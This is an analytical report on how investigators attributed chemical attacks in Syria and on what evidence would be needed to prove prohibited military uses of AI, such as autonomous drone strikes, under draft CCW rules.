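Several witnesses said they saw or heard aircraft early that morning, but another said he woke to explosions at about seven and that no aircraft flew over until around eleven. Two videos, filmed from different places, showed plumes of smoke over the town, and an aircraft was audible in both. Forensic analysts confirmed that both were filmed between 6.42 and 6.52. None of the plumes rose from the crater, so the videos are good evidence of an air raid that morning but do not show the chemical bomb.

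The Syrian government first said publicly that its air force bombed the town at about midday. An air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day. The airbase logbooks recorded two missions at the time of the chemical attack, with conventional bombs, against targets 8 and 18 kilometres away. One pilot said he had come no closer than seven to nine kilometres. The government said the other pilot had since been shot down and was missing. A flight map from another source put an aircraft about five kilometres from the town. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at these distances could hit the town, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path.

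So the JIM could place Syrian aircraft near the town at the right time, but could not confirm that one of them had attacked it.

The JIM had hospital records for 247 patients. In 57 of them, the admission time seemed to be earlier than the attack. Ten patients had apparently reached a hospital 125 kilometres away by seven o'clock, within half an hour of the earliest possible time of the attack. In one set of samples, a patient's urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative, which medical experts called impossible. They thought the samples had probably been contaminated. The JIM also noticed rescuers on film giving treatment that made no medical sense.

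The panel suggested poor training, chaos or attempts to make the scene look worse for the media as explanations. It did not investigate the admission times and acknowledged that it could not tell whether they resulted from bad record-keeping or staging. This was a serious omission, because investigators did not need to go near the crater to ask the hospitals how they recorded arrivals.

Even so, the recorded admission times give more reason to doubt the record-keeping than to doubt that people were poisoned. The FFM had watched medical staff take blood from survivors, and those samples showed exposure to sarin. To stage the attack, opponents of the government would have needed litres of sarin and a willingness to kill around 100 people in a town their own side held, and false admission times would have done little to help them.

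The panel based its conclusion on several findings that supported one another, none of which would have been enough alone. The crater suggested a bomb, Syrian aircraft were close by, the number of casualties implied a large amount of sarin, and chemical analysis linked that sarin to Syria's stockpile.

The sarin reportedly still present at the crater ten days later is weaker evidence of a large bomb than it looks. The panel took it as a sign of one because it estimated that a bomb would carry 150 to 250 litres and leave 10 to 15% of that on the ground, or 15 to 37.5 litres. The device in the government's account held only 25 litres. But if that device had left 60% of its contents on the road, it would have left 15 litres, as much as the bomb at the low end of the panel's estimate.

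The panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, which on its own scale meant it had "sufficient" evidence, the lowest of three grades. When the panel's head, Edmond Mulet, presented the case to the Security Council, he called the combined evidence "unmistakable", according to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*. He also acknowledged that some information was missing. The JIM had not established what type of aircraft dropped the bomb, where it took off, or who within the Syrian government was involved.

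Russia objected that the JIM had worked remotely, had not respected the chain of custody, and had not looked for sarin at the airbase. The JIM had decided that testing there was pointless, since a single bomb would leave little trace on a site of about ten square kilometres. Syria's representative complained that the words "likely" and "unlikely" appeared 32 times. This is a poor objection because an investigator who never used those words would be hiding the uncertainty. Kazakhstan, which wanted the investigation to continue, raised doubts that are harder to dismiss. It did not find the conclusion about the aircraft convincing and asked about the hospital times.

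### How far chemistry can identify a source

Investigators used impurities to link material from Khan Sheikhoun to Syria's stockpile. No manufactured chemical is completely pure, and its impurities depend on the ingredients and the method used to make it. When Syria gave up its chemical weapons, the OPCW kept samples of DF (methylphosphonyl difluoride), a sarin ingredient, and the rest of the stock was destroyed. The JIM had a laboratory compare five of these samples with the material from Khan Sheikhoun.

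All five samples contained hexafluorophosphate, and so did the material from Khan Sheikhoun. Experiments showed that making DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is hard to handle, produces this impurity. It does not form with another commonly used ingredient or during long storage, and distillation does not remove it. Two of the five samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF containing this second impurity, two more groups of by-products formed, and both were present in the material from Khan Sheikhoun.

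The JIM concluded that the DF very probably came from Syria. It stressed that this finding concerned the ingredient's origin, not who had released the sarin, since someone could in principle have stolen DF from the government and used it. Russia and Syria objected that another country could have produced the same chemical to incriminate the Syrian government. That country would have needed a chemical plant and the right production method. To reproduce the by-products, it would probably also have needed to know what impurities the Syrian stock contained. A state could do this, but it is much less likely than the DF having come from Syria.

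A chemical match between two samples is weaker evidence of a shared origin if unrelated samples would often match too. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), an April report by a group of scientific advisers, uses Bayes' theorem to explain how to calculate the strength of a match. Investigators first use everything else they know to estimate the odds that the samples share an origin. They then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory result if the samples share an origin divided by its probability if they don't.

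In the advisers' example, the laboratory result is 99% probable if the samples share an origin and 0.2% probable if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.002, or 495. If the investigators already thought a common origin 75% likely, their starting odds were 3 to 1. The new odds are 3 times 495, or 1,485 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.93%. If they had started at 1%, the same result would bring the odds to 5 to 1, or about 83%. A sceptical government can therefore accept the chemistry and still be less sure than the investigators that the samples share an origin.

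The 0.2% matters most in this calculation, and for chemical weapons it is the hardest figure to obtain. Laboratories can estimate it only from samples of known origin, made by different people in different ways. Police have thousands of drug seizures to compare, but chemical attacks are rare, and states hesitate to share data that might reveal how to make a nerve agent. The JIM described its markers as "believed to be unique", which was a reasonable expert judgement, but it did not estimate the chance that they were not unique.

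The OPCW's advisers recommend a dedicated database for this work. They also describe an exercise in which 14 laboratories are trying to match 19 unknown samples to their sources. Laboratories have matched samples well in several published studies, but the advisers still want the OPCW to agree on how to report such results and how much confidence to place in them.

Chemistry can be especially useful for ruling out a source. After the mustard attack at Marea on 1 September 2015, investigators considered whether Islamic State had used agent captured from the Syrian army. The impurities in the Marea samples came from an improvised version of the Levinstein production process. The government's mustard lacked these impurities and had those of a different method, the Meyer process. The IIT judged it extremely unlikely that the agent had come from a state stockpile.

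The IIT also found that the sarin used at Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 had an impurity profile similar to that of the sarin from Khan Sheikhoun. A forger is a less plausible explanation for three attacks within two weeks, in the same part of Syria and with closely matching sarin, than for one attack.

### A chlorine attack at Kafr Zita

This method is of little use in chlorine cases. Waterworks and factories buy chlorine legally in steel cylinders, so finding it does not point to a weapons programme. The drone in the convoy case poses the same problem.

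In chlorine cases, investigators have therefore focused on how the cylinder arrived. If they can show that it fell from a helicopter, they have strong evidence of who the attacker was, because the IIT knows of no case in which Syria's armed opposition flew crewed aircraft.

The IIT's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, applies this reasoning to an attack on Kafr Zita on the evening of 1 October 2016. A yellow cylinder landed above a cave system near a hospital, and chlorine injured at least 35 people but killed no one. The investigation started more than seven years later, and the team never reached the site, but the OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. The team considered 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside experts.

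It first tested whether the cylinder had released chlorine. Corrosion on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as corrosion on its body. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint was 21 times as concentrated near the neck as further down. Both results fit gas escaping from the top.

The team then considered whether someone had brought an old cylinder to the site to fake an attack. A brass valve had broken off in the cylinder's neck, and a photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack showed that the broken surface was reddish brown. Experiments showed that chlorine gas turns brass this colour by removing the zinc and leaving the copper, whereas bleach turns it dark green. After another chlorine attack, a similar surface had changed visibly within two weeks. The cylinder at Kafr Zita had therefore been exposed to chlorine recently, and the team knew of no other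 attack nearby that it could have come from.

It used the damage to work out how the cylinder had landed:

1. A ballistics expert simulated impacts until the model reproduced the bulge in the cylinder's nose. The best match was an impact at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground.
2. A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops to find the heights and speeds that would produce such an impact. A slow helicopter above 800 metres could have done it, as could a fast one above 550 metres.
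3. An aeroplane could have done it too, but only by flying unusually slowly at no more than 150 metres. The team thought this highly implausible, and 22 witnesses had described a helicopter.
4. The size of the weapon and the need to push it out by hand pointed to a transport helicopter of the Mi-8/17 type.

The IIT next looked for the helicopter's base among 13 airfields within range. Opposition forces held six, and the team excluded Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five people who watched for aircraft to warn residents, pointed to Hama.

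This last part of the case is the weakest. Syria's new authorities gave the IIT flight records from Hama, but the records showed no helicopter taking off at the right time. Experts advised that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but it means the team gave little weight to the missing entry, even though it would have counted a matching entry as evidence for its theory. The team also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the control tower, but it could not authenticate them and did not rely on them.

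Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria. The IIT found nothing to suggest that a Russian crew had carried out the attack, and the weapon's design linked the attack to Syrian government forces. The cylinder sat in a metal cradle with three fins. The team knew of no earlier attack with this design, but government forces used it repeatedly afterwards. Anyone trying to frame the government in October 2016 would have had to guess the design it would use later.

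The IIT concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama had dropped the cylinder. It said the helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. It also had information that the high command had delegated the authority to use chlorine to commanders in the field. These findings were more specific than the JIM's at Khan Sheikhoun, which named only the state. However, the IIT could assume that a person had decided to push the cylinder out of the helicopter, while a person may not have made the equivalent decision in the convoy strike.

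### The dispute over Douma

The longest dispute about any of these investigations concerns Douma, a town near Damascus where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. One yellow cylinder lay over a hole in a concrete roof terrace, above rooms where many of the victims were found. Another lay on a bed in a different building, beneath a hole in the ceiling. FFM inspectors reached Douma two weeks later. In March 2019, the FFM reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

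Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and their objections became public through leaks. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had studied the cylinders, thought the one on the roof was too lightly damaged to have broken through reinforced concrete. He thought an exploding shell better explained the hole. He could not see how the other cylinder had come through a ceiling with its valve intact and ended up on a bed. He concluded that both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

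Brendan Whelan, a chemist, objected to the handling of the laboratory results and the medical evidence. The samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which he said could have come from household products such as bleach. Toxicologists whom the OPCW consulted early in the investigation had doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. The victims had foamed heavily at the mouth and seemed to have collapsed quickly and close together, but chlorine is so irritating that people usually try to escape it. Whelan complained that managers had played down these doubts.

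In response, the OPCW pointed to separate analyses that the FFM had requested from three outside experts. They found the damage consistent with falling cylinders, and the roof lacked the pattern of fragments that an exploding shell would have left. The cylinder in the bedroom could have come through the ceiling, hit the floor and bounced. The OPCW also said in 2020 that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. The inspectors' supporters replied, with some justification, that this did not show the inspectors' arguments were wrong.

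In January 2023 the IIT published its own investigation, based on 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped both cylinders. The cylinder on the roof had broken open and quickly filled the building below with very high concentrations of chlorine, killing the 43 people. The one in the bedroom had leaked slowly.

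This account partly answers the medical objection. Very concentrated chlorine can disable people before they get far. Many Syrians had also learned to move to higher ground during a chemical attack, because most of the gases used are heavier than air. In this building, people who climbed the stairs would have moved towards the cylinder.

The evidence favours the IIT's conclusion. If someone placed the cylinders by hand, something else must have killed 43 people, and neither inspector established what it was. Henderson's questions about the holes were reasonable, and the FFM was right to seek several opinions on them. But the IIT is part of the OPCW, whose work the two inspectors had criticised, so its finding was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted the organisation. The FFM could have published the dissenting analyses as an annex in 2019, alongside its experts' replies. Outside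 engineers and chemists could then have compared the calculations without relying on leaks.

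## What would an investigation of AI use have to prove?

Investigators in Syria began with physical evidence. A laboratory can find traces of sarin in soil and blood days or weeks after an attack, whatever the attacker says. By contrast, software makes a decision in a fraction of a second, inside a computer that the weapon's explosion may destroy, and the decision leaves no trace in the victims' bodies.

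Sarin also has almost no lawful use, so a laboratory that identifies it has nearly established a violation. Investigators cannot establish a prohibited use of AI as directly. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out that the same armed drone could attack under remote control or under the control of its own computer, with only the control software differing. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that even the software may be the same, because autonomy could be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. The convoy drone has such a setting, so reading its code would not be enough to prove that it attacked autonomously.

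Part of the process also takes place outside the machine. A complete record of the drone's computations might show that a camera image matched a stored description of a truck, but not whether an officer had watched those trucks for an hour and written the description to fit them.

Chlorine is a closer parallel to AI than sarin is, because the CWC forbids chlorine only when someone means to use it as a weapon, so investigators have to prove what it was for. Software that recognises vehicles is also lawful in itself. Conn et al. (2025) describe autonomous capabilities as "ubiquitous" in modern weapons, in tasks from navigation to identifying targets. Finding such software in a drone is therefore little evidence of prohibited use, just as finding chlorine at a waterworks is little evidence of a chemical weapon.

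But in chlorine cases, once investigators had shown that a cylinder fell from a helicopter, they hardly needed to discuss its purpose, because legitimate uses of chlorine, such as purifying water, don't involve dropping it from the air. The damage from a drone strike gives no comparable clue, so the investigator has to turn to the attacker's equipment, records and personnel.

### Four things to prove

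Lawyers divide an offence into elements, which are the separate facts an accuser has to prove. A ban on a military use of AI would usually have four:

1. AI was present: the system contained software able to do the forbidden task.
2. The software did that task on this occasion. In the convoy case, it chose the target and did not merely steer the drone to a target that a person had chosen.
3. The human control that the rule requires was missing.
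4. The purpose was a prohibited one, such as attacking people, and not a permitted one, such as shooting down a missile.

The accused government needs to defeat only one of these elements. In the convoy case, it might concede that the drone had recognition software and that it meant to hit the trucks, but deny everything else. Doubts about the elements also add up, so an investigator who is 90% sure of each, based on independent evidence, is only about 66% sure of all four. In practice the evidence would overlap, since a record of the operator's commands would bear on both what the software did and what the human did. This overlap reduces the total doubt, but it also means that one forged record could mislead the investigator about two elements.

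The third element, a lack of human control, is hard to prove because no instrument can detect it the way a laboratory test can detect sarin. The investigator has to work out what someone in the operator's position could have known and done, and then whether the operator did it.

Under some rules, an investigator would not have to prove the first element. In a submission to the UN, the United States argued that a definition of autonomous weapons should depend on the function a machine performs, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes an Israeli weapon, Harpy, that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives at the source of a match. Experts could argue for a long time about whether that is AI, but they wouldn't need to settle that question under a definition based on function, because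 the weapon finds and attacks its own targets either way.

### What the draft treaty text would require

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, and its chair kept a running draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in these tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a human set the parameters of the target.

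The group adopted a final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that the words "is capable of" governed the whole definition, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function.

In the convoy case, if the drone was able to choose a truck by itself, it was probably an autonomous weapon under this definition, even if the operator chose the truck. The accused government could not escape the rules by showing that someone was flying the drone remotely that day. An investigator might establish that the drone could choose targets by itself from a captured drone of the same model, without knowing anything about the strike.

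There is an exception for a "specific group of targets". The chair said this meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system chooses its own targets does not qualify. The exception matters for some older designs. CNAS (2021) describes an American missile that would release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles selected by humans, after which each submunition would pick its own vehicle. An investigator would need the order behind the attack to apply the exception to such a weapon, because the same truck could be destroyed under an order for a specific group ("destroy the trucks now crossing the bridge") or for a category ("destroy military trucks in the valley").

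The definition forbids nothing by itself. The most important prohibition in the December draft is on using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this clause as an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

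To prove a breach of it, an investigator would have to reconstruct what people knew before the attack. Suppose tests had shown that the convoy drone mistook one civilian lorry in fifty for a military truck. A commander might reasonably accept that error rate in an empty desert, but he could foresee that it would be disastrous on a road full of refugees. The investigator would need the test results, the instructions that came with the drone, the limits the commander set on area and time, and his intelligence about who was on the road. If nobody had told the commander about the tests, the fault might lie with the officials who supplied the drone.

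Casualties are poor evidence of whether a weapon was properly tested and understood. A carefully tested weapon will sometimes hit the wrong vehicle, so an investigator could find no breach in a strike that killed civilians. An investigator could also find a breach in a strike that killed only soldiers, because a weapon that nobody understands will sometimes hit the right vehicle.

The December draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways for states to provide it. Each would give an investigator something to check:

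- Did a human assess whether the attack was lawful, within a responsible chain of command?
- What limits did the commander set on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks?
- Could the system significantly change its own mission without a human?
- Could someone switch it off in time, or would it disable itself?

Most of the answers are in orders, manuals and software settings that the accused state holds. But the word "should" introduces the list, so a state that ignored an item would not necessarily have broken a rule.

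The final report is weaker than the drafts. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply, but Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that it leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability would hurt an investigator most. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that a British delegate had told the group that the term concerned the ability to reconstruct the "decision logic" behind an AI system's outputs. She proposed relying on explainability instead, but the final text includes neither, so a state could fully comply with it while using a weapon whose choices nobody can reconstruct.

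The chair also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Without that paragraph, an investigator would have to tie nearly every accusation to a particular attack.

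None of these texts would forbid the convoy strike simply because an autonomous weapon attacked people. They forbid attacks on civilians, which other law already forbids. If the eleven people killed were soldiers, and the commander could anticipate and limit the drone's effects, the strike could be lawful even if software chose the target. The ICRC asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile (the description the weapon searches for) represents people. Even that ban might not cover the convoy strike, because a drone that searches for trucks has a target profile that represents trucks, even if it kills the people inside. The accused government would have an incentive to say that its drone was searching for vehicles, and the investigator would need the target profile to check.

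### When does approval stop being control?

Suppose the convoy drone's operator did take part. The software detected the trucks, drew a box around them on his screen and displayed a button for approving the attack. He pressed it four seconds later, as he had for 60 other targets that day.

On a formal reading, a human chose the target. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets or groups that an operator has selected, and it includes weapons that find potential targets and cue them to the operator. The CCW definition has a similar weakness. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so a state could argue that a person who presses a button intervenes in the engagement. The words "is capable of" don't bring the drone under the definition if it cannot fire without the button.

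The law on targeting offers a better test than whether a person pressed the button. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that what is about to be hit is that target. Sari thinks a machine can do some of this work, including parts that involve both fact and law. So an operator who leaves a task to the software has not automatically broken the law. But if the operator did none of the tasks, and had no time or information to do them, his approval added nothing to the machine's choice.

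Four seconds may be enough time to check a target or far too little, depending on what information the operator has. An operator who has watched a convoy since dawn can confirm it in one second, while another, given two minutes and a blurred still image, may be unable to tell an army truck from a bakery van. A reasonable place to draw the line is where the operator no longer has a realistic chance of refusing a wrong target. To find out whether the operator had that chance, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, how many other requests were waiting, and what happened to operators who refused.

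The operator's past decisions could help, but only if the investigator can compare them with what the targets turned out to be. A high approval rate alone proves little, since the software may simply be good. Suppose the software proposed 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the operator approved 98% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. He would have approved 882 right targets and 95 wrong ones, so about 9.7% of the approved targets would be wrong, compared with 10% if nobody had checked them. If he had rejected half of the wrong ones, the figure would fall to about 5.4%. Even a bad record wouldn't rule out that he looked carefully at this convoy.

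States have not agreed how much human control to require. Under the December draft, states would be asked to reduce automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement) only "as much as possible". In September, Türkiye recorded its view that the text does not require constant direct human control. Russia's delegate said that states should decide the forms and methods of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If they did, an investigator could test a state only against its own rules.

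Sari would rather leave the concept open than have states agree on a shallow definition that could steer later work in the wrong direction. That is sensible advice for treaty drafters, but it leaves investigators without a threshold. A careful investigator could still report the facts: four seconds, 60 targets, one blurred image. The treaty's members, including the accused state's allies, would then decide whether those facts amount to control.

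### The other candidate bans

Deceptive impersonation looks easiest to prove, at least under the Red Lines campaign's rule. The investigator has to show that a user was dealing with an AI, that nobody disclosed this, and that the user took the AI for a human. The user can supply the conversation. The investigator doesn't have to show that human control was missing, and a harmless motive is no defence. The main difficulty is that a company may claim one of its employees typed the messages. A breach of the EU's narrower rule on manipulation is harder to prove, because the investigator must also show that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

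Mass surveillance comes next, because the cameras, contracts and staff are usually still in place when an investigation begins. Where the law forbids indiscriminately collecting images of faces to build a recognition database, the database is evidence, much as a hidden stock of sarin is under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Purpose is harder to prove where the law makes exceptions. European police may in some circumstances use live face recognition to look for a missing person, and they could then use the same camera to search for people at a protest. Human control matters less here, since a ban on mass surveillance could apply even if an officer reviewed every match.

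The convoy strike is harder to investigate than either of these. Investigators have a definite event and perhaps some wreckage, but the prohibited act is a choice that may have left no outward sign.

An AI-run cyberattack would be harder still to prove. The victim may have good records of the break-in, but a human intruder and an AI agent can send the same commands to the same computer. Intruders also use AI to write their tools, so signs of AI don't show that it ran the attack. If a person told an agent to "disrupt the power company" and the agent chose which systems to enter, investigators would face the same problem of groups and categories as in the convoy case. But breaking into a power company is usually unlawful whoever does it, so a prosecutor might reasonably not try to prove that AI ran the attack.

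Delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI would be the hardest violation to prove. The forbidden act is an arrangement inside a secret command system that, ideally, is never used. The law could allow software to analyse radar warnings but would forbid it to order a launch. An intermediate case is a leader who has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's assessment, which raises the same problem as the four-second approval, with far higher stakes. An investigator would probably depend on a defector or a leaked procedure. An innocent state would also struggle to clear its name without revealing how its launch system works.

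### Can anyone verify a ban on use?

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and recommended looking for technical ways to make it verifiable. Altmann, who quotes the Commission, agrees with much of its assessment. Armies would find an inspection of their control software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the software passed, they could upload a different version soon afterwards. He thinks it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

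Altmann proposes checking attacks after they have happened. A treaty would require an accountable human to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and states would keep secure records of each attack. Investigators would then look for evidence of human control instead of having to prove its absence. If the treaty made the records compulsory, a state that could not produce them would have broken a rule whether or not a human had controlled the attack. Altmann admits that the idea needs development and testing, and that researchers still have to study how states might cheat.

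Kallenborn also wants to shift attention from production to use, but relies less on the accused state's help. He suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, large numbers of drones that adapt together to events, and clues in captured drones. He expects this to strengthen norms and discourage the worst violations, but not to deter every one. His clues are weakest in the hardest cases. A strike within a tenth of a second may rule out a human decision at that moment, but one after four seconds is consistent with a careful operator, a careless one or none at all. Kallenborn acknowledges that a large group of drones may also be following preprogrammed routes.

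The Commission's judgement holds for inspections before an attack, but it is too broad for investigations of use. Some violations would leave strong evidence. For example, if investigators captured a drone that had no means of receiving commands, they could be fairly sure that nobody had directed it in flight. They would still have to rule out that someone had picked the target before launch.

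## What evidence does an autonomous weapon leave behind?

Even a drone that explodes usually leaves some parts behind, and many drones crash before they reach a target. Kallenborn points out that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones because they lose so many. Investigators can collect the lost drones, take them apart, and examine their parts, software and stored data to learn what they were and how someone used them. This work is called drone forensics.

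*Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the journal of the British defence think tank RUSI, describes drone forensics as an important new method for law enforcement and for national and global security. Police can use it, for instance, to find out who flew a drone over a prison. In his own essay, which draws on that article, Kallenborn applies drone forensics to the harder question of whether a person or a program chose the target.

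### What the wreckage can show

Software that recognises objects in video needs a lot of computing power, so drones that use it often carry a small computer with an AI chip. An investigator who finds the chip learns little about who chose the target, because the same chip can guide the drone by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or keep it aimed at a truck that an operator has already marked. Kallenborn treats the absence of a chip as much stronger evidence, because a drone without one probably can't attack autonomously. This inference is most reliable for drones that find targets by camera. The radar-seeking Harpy does a simpler job that may not need an AI chip.

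Nearly every attack drone has a camera because human pilots and software both need one, so its presence doesn't show which was in control. But the type of camera can help investigators test a claim about this. If they know its resolution, they can work out how large a truck would have looked from a given distance. Suppose the convoy drone turned towards the trucks from three kilometres away, when each was four pixels wide in the image. The software could hardly have recognised them, so a person probably sent the drone in that direction.

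Kallenborn considers a missing radio receiver strong evidence that a weapon operated autonomously. But a drone without a receiver may still have had a human operator, because some drones are steered through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them in flight. STM, a Turkish state-owned arms company, offers such a cable as an option on one of its attack drones. An explosion can also destroy a receiver, so investigators who have only fragments can't assume that the drone never had one. Finding a receiver is less informative, because it doesn't show that anyone was using it. The operator may have lost the signal to jamming several minutes before the attack.

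Flight logs can give an investigator more direct evidence of whether an operator or the weapon made the decision to attack. Suppose the convoy drone's log showed that the control link failed at 14.02 and that the drone turned towards the second truck at 14.05. If the accused government claimed that an operator chose the target and ordered the attack, it would have to say that he did both before 14.02. The log could confirm or refute this only if it recorded every command with its time, rather than just the drone's position and height.

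Stored video shows what the camera recorded, but not whether anyone was watching at the time. It is more useful if it includes the boxes that recognition software draws around objects, because investigators could then see which vehicles the software had recognised and when it locked onto one.

If investigators can read the software, they can learn which objects it looks for, how closely an object must match before the drone attacks, and whether the program waits for an operator's approval. If they also have the settings from that flight, they can run the software on an identical computer with pictures of the convoy and see which truck it selects. If it selects the truck that the drone hit, that is only moderate evidence that the software chose the target, because a person might have chosen the same truck, especially if it was the largest or the first in line.

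Military designers try to prevent this kind of examination. Kallenborn mentions self-destruct devices and sophisticated encryption, which leaves investigators with data they cannot read without the key. *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* (Parmar and Chaudhary, 2026) also lists proprietary data formats and volatile storage as obstacles. A computer normally keeps the data it is working on in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, so details of the last decision may be lost on impact even if the chip survives. Parmar and Chaudhary tested their method on the DJI Mavic 3 Classic, a consumer drone. For commercial models like this, investigators may have known parts and software to compare with what they find. They seldom have these for a military drone, and with a home-built one they must first identify the parts.

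An investigator should not treat encryption as a sign of guilt, since an army would want to keep its enemy from reading a drone's software whether or not it had used the drone lawfully. This would change if a treaty required states to keep records that investigators could read.

The victim's army will often reach the wreckage before investigators do, and someone with the right tools can alter files on an unprotected chip. The investigators of the tear gas canister at Illinka had a similar problem, because careful handling after collection cannot prove what happened to an item before it was collected. Investigators can therefore rely more safely on a log that agrees with evidence from another source, such as a bystander's video of the drone's last turn.

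### What people and sensors can observe from outside

One of Kallenborn's clues is a reaction too fast for a human. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and a remote pilot must also wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. If a truck came out of a tunnel and the drone began to turn towards it a twentieth of a second later, the turn was too fast to be a pilot's reaction to the truck.

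Software that follows a target chosen by a human makes equally fast corrections when the target moves, so speed alone would not show that software had chosen the truck. The investigator would have to show that the drone reacted to a new target, and that nobody had marked this truck before it entered the tunnel. To time the reaction, he would also need a recording of both the truck appearing and the drone turning. An ordinary phone video, at 30 frames a second, is precise enough, but few bystanders would have filmed both.

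The size of a group of drones is another possible sign of autonomy. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack together. The argument is much weaker for 20 drones, because an army can easily find 20 pilots.

The behaviour of a group of drones may reveal more than the number of drones in it. If defenders shoot down one drone and another immediately changes course to attack the first one's target, the drones are probably dividing tasks among themselves. Drones on a preprogrammed route would stay on course. But a commander might have given the group a list of targets and let the drones decide only which drone attacked each target. An observer on the ground could not distinguish this from an attack in which the drones had found the targets themselves.

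### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2020 the internationally recognised government, with Turkish help, drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that drones had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The weapons it named included STM's Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between the operator and the drone.

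The Panel claimed less than many readers thought. It wrote that the attackers were ordinary armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and did not specify which had hit any particular convoy. Its sentence about the weapons being programmed not to require a connection also leaves open whether an operator was involved in a given attack, because a drone that does not require a connection may still have one.

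The Panel also did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes. A Verge article reproduced in the ICRC's casebook says the Panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks, but in the Panel's text the phrase refers to those forces' Pantsir air defence systems.

The evidence for autonomy was thin. For its account of how new weapons had changed the war, the Panel cited confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, its own continuing work and comments on social media. An annex contains an infographic on the Kargu-2. The passage gives no date or place for an autonomous attack, and cites no examination of a recovered drone's software, logs or radio. According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa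 propre initiative en Libye*, the Panel collected most of its evidence remotely because of the war and the Covid pandemic. The Panel complained that Turkey had not replied in any detail to its questions about arms shipments.

The Panel was more demanding on other subjects. Before it classed a ship as suspicious, it looked for several of twelve indicators, such as a switched-off tracking signal or containers arranged to hide the deck. It used no comparable list for autonomy and didn't need one, because delivering a Kargu-2 to Libya violated the embargo whether or not the drone chose its own targets. A body that investigates autonomous attacks could agree on a similar list of indicators before it receives its first accusation.

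Turkish officials denied that the drones had chosen targets, but their accounts differ on whether humans controlled the flight. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, who led Turkey's defence industry agency, said the country could field drones able to choose targets but attacked only targets it had identified with complete certainty. He said humans also controlled the flight to the target. Anonymous military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said the drones reached the target areas autonomously before operators on the ground decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator pressed a button and could still cancel the attack, EurAsian Times reported.

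In all three accounts, a human makes the final decision, but the accounts come from people with an interest in denying the allegation, so a flight log would have been more persuasive.

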